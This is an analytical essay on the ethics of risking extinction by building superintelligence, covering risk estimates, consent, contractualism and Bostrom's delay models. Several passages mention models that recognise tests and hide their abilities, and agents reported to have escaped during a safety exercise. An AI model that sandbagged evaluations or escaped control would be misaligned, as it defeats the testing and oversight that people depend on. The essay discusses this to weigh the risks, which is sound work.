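Another way is to ask people what risk they would accept. In February 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed a "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*. He defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest extinction risk at which AI development may continue, and counts AI's possible help against other threats among the benefits of taking the 2 percent risk. Aaronson hoped for that help too, but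 his definition mentions only knowledge. The difference matters because someone might accept a 2 percent risk to prevent a nuclear war but not to get a quantum theory of gravity.

Häggström won't state his own parameter, but he warns against applying one to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk and the risks were independent, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, or about 0.49 after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2 percent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or roughly one in 1,700.

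Real releases are probably not independent. Labs use similar training methods, so a flaw that makes one model dangerous may be present in the others. Suppose a shared method had a 2 percent chance of being deadly, and the first model trained with it would reveal whether it was. The total risk over 35 releases would still be 2 percent, and if the first release was safe, the rest would be too. But a flaw may also stay harmless until some model is capable enough to act on it. In that case, safe releases would be weak evidence about later ones, and the risk would grow with each generation. The figure of 35 is an illustration rather than a forecast, but a lab that considers only its own next model will miss most of the total risk.

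### What the builders believe

Some people at the labs have put the risk far above 2 percent. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei estimated it at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Altman gave no number that year, but described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May 2023, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis all signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI.

When Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent in September 2026, he also admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. His colleague Samuel Marks said that extinction, or something similarly bad, could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible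 loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Critics said in Axios that the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. That could explain an executive's warning, but it doesn't explain Jacob Coxon's well, since he had just resigned.

The estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within the next decade. Émile Torres reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also estimated about one in ten, but for any existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that these figures sound scientific without having data behind them, but changes the period of Hubinger's estimate from the "next decade" to "by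 2030".

A personal probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance finds it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Other people can check such beliefs about repeated events, for example by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of the days when a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one.

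Aaronson was unusually frank about where his own number came from. He gave a 2 percent probability that superintelligent AI would destroy all humans. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, explained that his friends who worry about AI would find about 50 percent sane, that his other friends would find about 0.1 percent sane, and that he took the geometric mean:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

He was half joking, and hoped both camps would sneer at him equally. His estimate of the risk happens to match his Faust parameter, which is the risk he would accept.

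Shendruk and Gold are right that these numbers are not measurements. But the lack of data undermines a confident low estimate as much as a confident high one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recounts that Rose Hadshar, after reviewing the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A sincere estimate also matters morally, even if it is a poor forecast, because people are responsible for what they believe they are doing. A driver who thinks the jump has a one-in-ten chance of killing his passengers can't excuse himself by saying the number was only a guess.

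### Why medical consent does not carry over

A doctor needs a patient's consent before trying a dangerous treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this rule gives one non-expert a veto, even against many expert physicians. The rule works in medicine because a treatment mostly affects the person who receives it. If superintelligence required the consent of all 8 billion people, a single refusal would stop it, and the same rule would have stopped most railways, dams and power stations.

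Häggström takes the resulting dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everyone a veto would in effect forbid any project that affects many people, and halt the technological progress that created so much wealth. But Hansson thinks anything weaker doesn't deserve to be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Häggström thinks geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, is perhaps the closest analogy to superhuman AI. Pak-Hang Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* examines three kinds of consent that might apply to geoengineering.

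Explicit consent requires asking people, but nobody can ask everyone, let alone people who aren't born yet. It is also hard to inform people properly about effects that scientists don't understand, and nobody can opt out of a changed climate. Superintelligence raises the same problems. If a chatbot's successor escaped control, even people who had refused to use the chatbot would have to live with the consequences.

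Implied consent is inferred from people's behaviour, such as accepting another technology with similar risks. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT by February 2023, but doing so is hardly agreeing to a risk of extinction, and no technology that people have accepted carries a comparable risk. Wong adds that this approach gives power to whoever claims to know the objective level of risk, since that person can infer everyone else's consent.

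Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Since nobody has actually agreed, it is unclear why hypothetical consent should bind anyone. People with different ideas of a good life would also agree to different things. Someone who longs for an end to ageing and someone who wants humans to keep running the world may both be reasonable.

Aaronson responds to the demand for consent by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. Nobody gave them that right, but those inventions couldn't kill everyone at once.

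An emergency might also justify acting without consent. Writing as the climate crisis worsens and action remains slow, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute and can be overridden. To borrow this argument, AI developers would have to identify a similarly grave emergency that only superintelligence could end in time.

### Could a vote replace individual consent?

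Häggström proposes "democratically legitimate collective consent" instead. This would require well-informed voters and election campaigns centred on AI risk, and in August 2025 he saw neither. Pollsters have asked Americans about superintelligence many times since, but answering a poll doesn't authorise anyone to build it.

Wong describes a similar proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer. They would accept a decision on geoengineering made by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. With superintelligence, it is difficult both to represent everyone affected and to respect their rights.

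American voters could permit or forbid what American labs do, but they couldn't accept the risk on behalf of the other 96 percent of the world's population. Even a treaty among all governments would lack the consent of many people whose governments don't represent them.

Rights limit what a majority may do to those who voted against it. Majorities do impose some deadly risks. Legislators who raise a speed limit can expect more deaths, and people who opposed the change still have to use the roads. But the added risk to each person is small, the dissenters also get home faster, and a later legislature can lower the limit. A 10 percent risk of extinction is thousands of times larger than the risks people usually vote on, and no later vote could reverse the outcome. Democratic consent could therefore justify the upheaval that a safe superintelligence would bring, and perhaps a small remaining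 danger, but it is hard to see how it could justify a risk as high as the one Hubinger gives.

### A principle nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, which holds that an action is right only if it is justifiable to every person. This offers a way to judge a risk without counting votes or adding up deaths. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that being justifiable to everyone means following principles that no individual could reasonably reject for personal reasons. Contractualists compare complaints one by one, so they would save one person from a terminal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

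The 8,000 expected deaths therefore don't count in this argument, because nobody can add 8 billion small complaints into a big one. Bostrom's future people don't count either, at least as an impersonal loss, because Scanlon doesn't accept impersonal values as grounds for rejecting a principle (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020, *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*).

Contractualists disagree about risk, as Rüger illustrates with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Frick's "ex ante" approach is to judge each child's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If death counts as 0, full health as 10 and life with a paralysed leg as 8, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99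 to every child, so it is justifiable to each of them. The "ex post" approach is to judge the result instead. With the risky vaccine, about a thousand children will die, and each has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the safe vaccine is the right one.

The ex ante approach can be surprisingly permissive about superintelligence. Suppose that someone's life is worth 8 and that a successful superintelligence would raise it to 10. The gamble improves that person's prospects if the risk of extinction is below 20 percent. For someone whose life is already worth 9.5, the limit is 5 percent. These values are invented, but they show that people with good lives have the strongest complaint against haste, while a dying person may have a stronger one against delay. People also differ in how much risk they will accept for the same benefit. Scharding (2021) objects in *Contractualism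 and risk preferences* that some people could reasonably reject the risk thresholds these theories set. The same objection applies to making Aaronson's 2 percent a standard for everyone.

Rüger rejects Frick's approach because of cases like this one. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfigurements that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, any hostage could be the one in danger, and letting the villain kill that person gives each hostage an expected well-being of 9.62, compared with 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Rüger sees no reason why Zeta should die just because the glass has been painted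 over.

The objection is good, but it has less force against a risk of extinction, where everyone lives or everyone dies, so no unidentified person is doomed for the benefit of the others. The ex post approach is weaker here for the same reason. It forbids the risky vaccine because a million separate chances make some deaths practically certain, but with a single 2 percent chance of extinction, most likely nobody will die.

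*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to discount people's complaints by the objective risk, regardless of what the person choosing knows. Builders then couldn't justify the gamble by citing their own low estimates of it. But since nobody knows the objective risk of superintelligence, builders couldn't tell whether they were acting rightly.

### The burden of proof and the first atomic bomb

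Because the probability is unknown, the burden of proof matters. Häggström puts it on developers, who should convincingly show that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also puts the burden on those who want to build more general intelligence, because nobody has established that such intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. It argues that they should show the risks are manageable, but adds that this doesn't mean AGI should be prohibited.

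Häggström doubts that the labs' safety tests can meet the burden. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and users may discover abilities that the testers missed. A clever model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do. And a lab has to run a model to test it, which is itself risky if the model is dangerous. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is an example. But Häggström goes too far when he calls such testing "strictly speaking, useless", because tests can show that a model is dangerous even when they can't establish that it is safe.

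Häggström's precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, and three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, confirmed that view in a closer study but called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead anyway. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own and called for further research. OpenAI released the model alongside the report.

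The physicists' report dates from 1946, a year after the test, so its last sentence is imperfect evidence of what they thought beforehand. The labs are also in a weaker position in one respect. The physicists had a specific danger in mind and could calculate whether burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it. Nobody can do a similar calculation for the goals of a trained model. The bomb is an even worse precedent on consent, since the project was secret and the people at risk didn't know there was anything to object to. The atmosphere's survival showed that the physicists were right about nitrogen, but not that they were entitled to decide for everyone.

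### When going ahead would not be wrong

People endanger each other all the time. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker points out that anyone who drives to work may run somebody over, and anyone who plays outside might catch the disease that ends humanity. Imposing a risk of death therefore can't be wrong in itself. Häggström makes much the same point about crossing the street, so the two mainly disagree about how large the risk is.

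By Häggström's argument, someone who sincerely puts the risk near zero does no wrong, so a sceptic like Cal Newport has no more reason to ask for the world's consent than a pedestrian does. But a sincere belief must also be formed carefully. If a taxi driver thinks the jump is safe but hasn't looked at the gap, his passengers still have a right to complain.

Other people think holding back is just as dangerous. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, wrote that he could imagine a story that begins with GPT-5 and ends with everyone dead, but could equally imagine one that ends with the world saved from "various natural stupidities". He often thinks of the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, certain they were protecting humanity. In his view, they forced it to burn more fossil fuels and helped cause the climate crisis. They too imposed a risk on people who had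 never agreed to it. Unlike extinction, however, a country's decision to reject nuclear power can be reversed.

Other threats to the world justify building superintelligence now only if waiting would be about as dangerous as building. If superintelligence could prevent a disaster forty years from now, a safer version built in twenty years could prevent it too. Someone with good reason to think that humanity has a 10 percent chance of destroying itself during the wait could accept Hubinger's estimate and keep building without contradicting Häggström. A builder who doesn't believe that needs some other justification, such as the claim that a less careful rival would otherwise build superintelligence first.

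## What would a delay cost, and who would bear it?

AI developers who want to justify haste can point to the people who will die during a delay. Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to surgery, and objects to writers who compare it to Russian roulette. In his example, a patient with severe heart disease can expect to live several more months, with a slowly rising risk of a fatal attack. A bypass operation might kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying first.

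Bostrom compares humanity to a patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly of ageing and disease. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom argues that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence.

A year's delay would lead to those 62 million deaths only if superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths. If it would prevent only half, the delay would lead to half as many. A slow rollout would change the estimate less, because a year's delay would still put off every cure by a year. The comparison with a heart patient also leaves out consent, since the patient chooses for himself.

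### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He estimates that without it, people would live another 40 years on average, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which would give people another 1,400 years on average.

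If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The general rule also allows for better lives. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

If life after the launch were ten times as good, the limit would rise to 99.7 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if all 60 years were twice as good.

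In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that a 97 percent risk is "acceptable". The figure is only the point where life expectancy breaks even. It also comes from comparing building superintelligence with never building it, while most people who want a pause would allow it eventually.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Suppose the risk P starts at p0 and falls by a constant proportion r each year. Waiting one more year then has three effects on an average person:

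- The risk falls by r × P, and surviving the launch is worth 1/m1 years, so the person gains rP/m1 years.
- The person lives through the year of waiting, which adds 1 year.
- The person has a chance m0 of dying before the launch and missing its benefits, which costs m0(1 − P)/m1 years.

Waiting is worthwhile while the gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by m1 gives the rule

rP > m0(1 − P) − m1

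In words, people should keep waiting while the yearly fall in risk is larger than m0(1 − P) − m1. The two sides are equal when P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), and the risk reaches that level after

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

This matches the formula in the paper's appendix. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls continuously at 10 percent a year, with m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400. At first, a year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk and loses the equivalent of 1.2 points, so waiting is clearly better. The gain and the loss become equal after roughly nine and a half years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

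Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 80 percent, Bostrom would wait 1.9 years if research removed 90 percent of the remaining risk each year, and 13.8 years if it removed 10 percent. If it removed none, he would launch immediately, since waiting would achieve nothing. A reader who recalculated the results found one mistake, which the formula confirms: the wait for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

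A larger problem is that the model's death rate is too high in the early years. A rate of one in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths among today's 8 billion people in the first year of a delay, over three times the rate implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Forty years is a fair average for remaining life, but most people are still far from old age, so relatively few will die in the next decade. With today's actual death rate of about 0.8 percent a year, the best time to launch in the same example is after about 20 years, when the risk is about 7 percent. That wait is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best wait in this example is therefore between nine and a half and 20 years.

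### Discounting, better lives and fear of risk

Bostrom then considers people who care less about a year of life the further off it is, which economists model with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 more years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people have now, instead of 35 times as much. If safety research made no progress, launching would be worthwhile only at a risk below about 44 percent. The 97 percent limit thus depends on people valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year.

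The prospect of better lives after the launch is a reason to launch sooner. If the improvement is large enough, even discounting the future favours speed, because impatient people want the better life soon.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, which suggests that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. He takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics. Nobody knows whether the effect stays the same over centuries.

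| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

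Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. That holds in the first two columns, where research steadily removes the risk, but in the last column the best delay ranges from 14 to 76 years. Evan Hubinger's doubts about Anthropic's alignment work suggest that progress could be as slow as in that column.

### Fast to the capability, slow to deploy

In these models, all waiting time is equally useful, but Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists. Researchers could then study that system directly instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use its abilities in their work. He assumes they could cut the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months and 25 percent over the following year. After that, progress would slow to 5 or 10 percent a year, and eventually to 2 percent.

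With those numbers, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away, the starting risk of extinction is 20 percent, and safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year until then. If nobody can change the date, the best pause after reaching AGI is 3.6 months, and the risk at deployment is about 8 percent. If developers can speed up, Bostrom would have them reach AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years. They would then deploy it four years earlier, at a risk of about 10.5 percent.

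The 70 percent is an assumption, and much of the case for hurrying depends on it. In Bostrom's models, all the danger from the AI itself also comes at launch, so a finished system is harmless while it stays in the lab. But the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were in a safety exercise at the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) handles this better by separating the danger of each step forward from the danger of keeping the system a lab already has. A pause removes only the first danger. If an undeployed system can escape, a long pause is safer before anyone builds the system than after.

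In another version, nobody knows how risky the system is. Developers test it each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The gains are small because the tests can separate terrible systems from passable ones, but not a 20 percent risk from a 10 percent one. They would be smaller still if the system recognised the tests. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

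### Who gains from haste, and who gains from waiting

People with different chances of dying soon have conflicting interests in how long to wait, and an average hides this. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone. Putting her death rate into his rule gives a negative loss from waiting, so if she cares only about length of life, she should want to wait for as long as she stays that healthy and the risk keeps falling. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year should want the launch within about a month if the risk is 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year.

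A delay would hurt the old and the sick most, while haste would endanger the young and healthy. Poor and unhappy people also have more to gain from gambling on a better world. Many ethicists give extra weight to benefits for the worse off (prioritarianism), and Bostrom thinks this view favours an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he notes that their people still have fewer years left to live on average.

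Bostrom rejects the view that children have more to lose from a launch that goes wrong because people who reach 70 have already had a full life. He admits that this view would make the best delay significantly longer. But old age seems to add little because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study said they would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

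Yet older people aren't asking for speed. The AI Policy Institute found that they worry more about AI than young people do. Bostrom allows for this mismatch, since people may hold different beliefs about the risk, and a grandmother may care more about her grandchildren's prospects than her own. He thinks such concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because young people also love their parents and grandparents.

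The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours. If 1 percent of people got 1,400 years and the rest got nothing, launching would still raise the average at any risk below about 25 percent, but 99 percent of people would be risking their lives for no benefit.

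Another commenter based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also be read as the share of humanity that a launch kills. Killing 97 percent of people to give the rest 1,400 years of life would then score the same as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, though nearly anyone would call such killing monstrous. Bostrom answered that the simple model ignores distribution, and that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. He added that a lottery leaves some people dead and others thriving, which egalitarians would object to. His reply works for extinction, which leaves no survivors to benefit from the deaths. It doesn't settle the conflict between the young and the old, because an early launch risks young people's lives partly for the sake of people who wouldn't live until a later one.

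### Objections to counting life-years

Olle Häggström was appalled that Bostrom says nothing about consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also accuses Bostrom of writing a "deniability clause". He argues that by announcing that he considers only existing people, Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion as the result of a calculation. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first.

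Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy, and he told critics that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position. But he presents the surgery analogy as the right one, without that qualification. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution, shared his abstract, which mentions the person-affecting stance but doesn't explain how much that stance leaves out.

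Häggström's better argument is about what people want. He doubts that people would accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the burden of proof is on anyone who would take that gamble for other people. Overriding their preferences on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalistic, and it would put everyone's life at risk.

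Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a related objection in the comments, that people want their children to be happy, want to understand the world they live in, and don't want it to end. Bostrom replied that he had covered concern for relatives, that AI might explain the world better than anyone does now, and that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk. But people alive today have that wish, so a view that counts their interests should arguably count it too. It is unclear how strong the wish is. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and research by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, didn't find extinction uniquely bad.

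Bostrom also treats death as the worst outcome in his models. A commenter feared that a few powerful people might align superintelligence to themselves and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Any chance of a fate worse than death lowers the risk people should accept.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer wait. If the death rate fell to one in 1,400 as soon as AGI became possible, then with a 50 percent starting risk and AGI available today, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he models eight scenarios for safety research. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which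 is another reason to pause late. The complaint is fair, because his main results in effect assume no such breakthrough. He was more hopeful about cryonics, which means freezing people after death so that future medicine might revive them. He thinks existing methods may work, but hardly anyone signs up.

Critics and supporters also disagreed about whether delay harms anyone. One commenter called slower medical progress a forgone benefit rather than a harm, since nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. Another answered that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head does harm the patient. Both are right about their own examples. A researcher who quits resembles the retiring scientist, while a legislature that forbids everyone to continue is closer to the gunman, though it may be preventing a greater harm. The same patients die in either case, so the distinction affects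 who is to blame for a delay more than whether the delay is worth it.

### If future people count

On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, so extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom helped make this view influential. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he treated reducing existential risk as the main moral priority from an impersonal perspective. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary, he also noted in the book that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

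The two views can use almost the same timing rule. The difference is in what makes waiting dangerous. From the impersonal perspective, ordinary deaths during the wait hardly matter if humanity survives, so the yearly death rate gives way to *h*, the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs these two dangers against each other. To maximise the chance that humanity survives, people should wait while

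rP > h(1 − P)

In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, people should wait about 39 years and launch at a risk of 1 percent, instead of waiting nine and a half years and launching at 19 percent. If that chance is 1 percent a year, they should wait 17 years and launch at 9 percent. So even the impersonal view favours some speed if the world is dangerous enough without AI.

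Bostrom's results also change a good deal if existing people make a small sacrifice for all future generations. A commenter calculated what would happen if they gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls 10 percent a year, existing people do best by launching after eight months, which gives them 1,120 more years of life on average. Giving up 10 percent would leave them with 1,008 years and let them wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent instead of 19. In every case the commenter tried, the sacrifice allowed at least four more years of delay.

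Bostrom defends the narrower analysis as one voice in a "moral parliament", where someone who is unsure which ethical theory is right gives each some influence. That is a good reason to study the person-affecting view, but the commenter's result shows that even a little influence for the other side would lengthen the delay. A further objection is that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on any scheme that offered it a decent chance of immortality, and people alive today are glad that none did.

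### How a pause can backfire

Even a delay that looks right in a model could go wrong in practice. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or just a campaign for one, might do damage. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and one commenter dismissed most of them as straw men.

A pause that comes too early may achieve little and make people unwilling to stop again when it would help. This was a fair worry about the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause, since studying models like GPT-4 for that long would have taught researchers little about today's agents. The worry is less convincing now that AI does much of the work of building its successors. People who warn of a catastrophe could also lose credibility if nobody heeds them and no catastrophe follows. So far their warnings have gained support instead. No lab paused in 2023, but by 2026 the heads of some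 of those labs were asking for a slower pace.

A pause could also drive the work to less careful companies, less cooperative countries or secret programmes. An exemption for national security would push it towards the military, where there is less public oversight. Campaigners might even intensify the race by persuading governments that the technology is worth racing for. The danger depends partly on how likely rivals think a catastrophe is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which pausing becomes a country's best response once the risk of catastrophe is high enough, even without goodwill. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but he puts that lead at a few months at most.

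The objection about stored-up computing power is that if a pause stops companies from training large models while chips and training methods keep improving, the first model after the pause could be a much bigger jump than any before it, and society would have had no practice with the steps in between. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also notes that a lab that waits has more computing power when it resumes. The commenter replied that a successful pause would stop progress in chips and methods too. Stopping progress is easier for chips, which come from large factories, than for training methods, which a few people can work on with modest equipment. A better remedy is to limit how much stronger each new model may be once training resumes.

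Other items on the list are political. Badly written rules could create paperwork without reducing the danger, and a recession could make people more hostile to one another. Some campaigners might turn violent. AI companies might unite against their critics and sideline their own safety researchers. These risks are real but not specific to pauses, since any serious attempt to regulate a powerful industry may provoke a backlash. Polarisation along party lines has been limited so far, and Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both want to stop superintelligence. Bostrom also concedes that even a failed campaign may do some good, for example by making funding for safety research look like the moderate alternative.

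Bostrom's last worry is that a short pause might never end. People often put off something unpleasant, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to get into the cold water a minute from now. The people in charge might also always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. Bostrom's own model avoids this problem as long as safety research keeps reducing the risk, though a commenter thought each new generation would repeat the calculation and ask for the same delay. The model's rule is to launch once the risk falls to a set level, about 19 percent in the main example. That level stays the same whenever someone repeats the calculation, so each year of progress brings the launch a year closer.

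A real pause has no built-in end, and if the authorities refused to lift a tightly enforced international ban, development could not continue anywhere. On the person-affecting view, a permanent ban would deprive everyone now alive of the chance of a much longer life. Legislators could reduce the risk of a permanent ban by making it expire unless they vote to renew it, though it could then end before superintelligence was safe.

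## Does it matter if one researcher refuses?

Slower AI development may save lives or lead to more deaths, but one researcher's refusal has neither effect unless it changes the pace. Many researchers doubt that it would. According to the Prindle Institute's *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*, Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI, consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

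The excuse combines a factual claim, that someone else would have done the same work, with a moral claim, that this makes doing it acceptable. Companies and governments make much the same excuse by pointing to their rivals. Philosophers have mostly disputed the moral claim, but the factual claim is often doubtful too.

### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams tested the moral claim in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) with the imagined case of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George has poor health and small children, and he can't find a job, so his wife has to support the family. An older colleague offers him work in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George declines, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with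 more zeal.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, should tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams disagrees. In his view, each person is especially responsible for what he does himself, as opposed to what others do after he stands aside. If George had to give up his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans changed which choice had the best consequences, his life would hardly be his own. Williams calls such a demand an attack on George's integrity.

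By this reasoning, a researcher who believes her lab is risking everyone's lives may refuse to take part, even if a more reckless engineer replaces her. But the same reasoning applies to any sincere conviction, so a colleague convinced that superintelligence will cure cancer would compromise her integrity by leaving. The argument also focuses on George rather than the people the weapons might kill, who would presumably prefer that he take the job.

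### Harms that many people do together

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) separates two excuses that people often confuse. One is that a single contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the second, each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he harmed no one, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answers that fractions of a harm count, so a bandit who takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people does as much harm as one who steals a whole lunch.

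So a researcher can't excuse herself by saying that she is only one of a thousand. Glover is more sympathetic to the other excuse, that someone else will do it anyway. If that is true, and nothing else changes, then refusing prevents no harm, and he doubts that keeping one's hands clean is reason enough to refuse. He adds that something else usually does change, for example because other people follow the refuser's lead. His fractions work less well for extinction, which can't be divided into many small harms. A small slowdown might change nothing, or it might give someone enough time to find a fatal flaw, so the researcher has to consider the chance that her work makes the difference.

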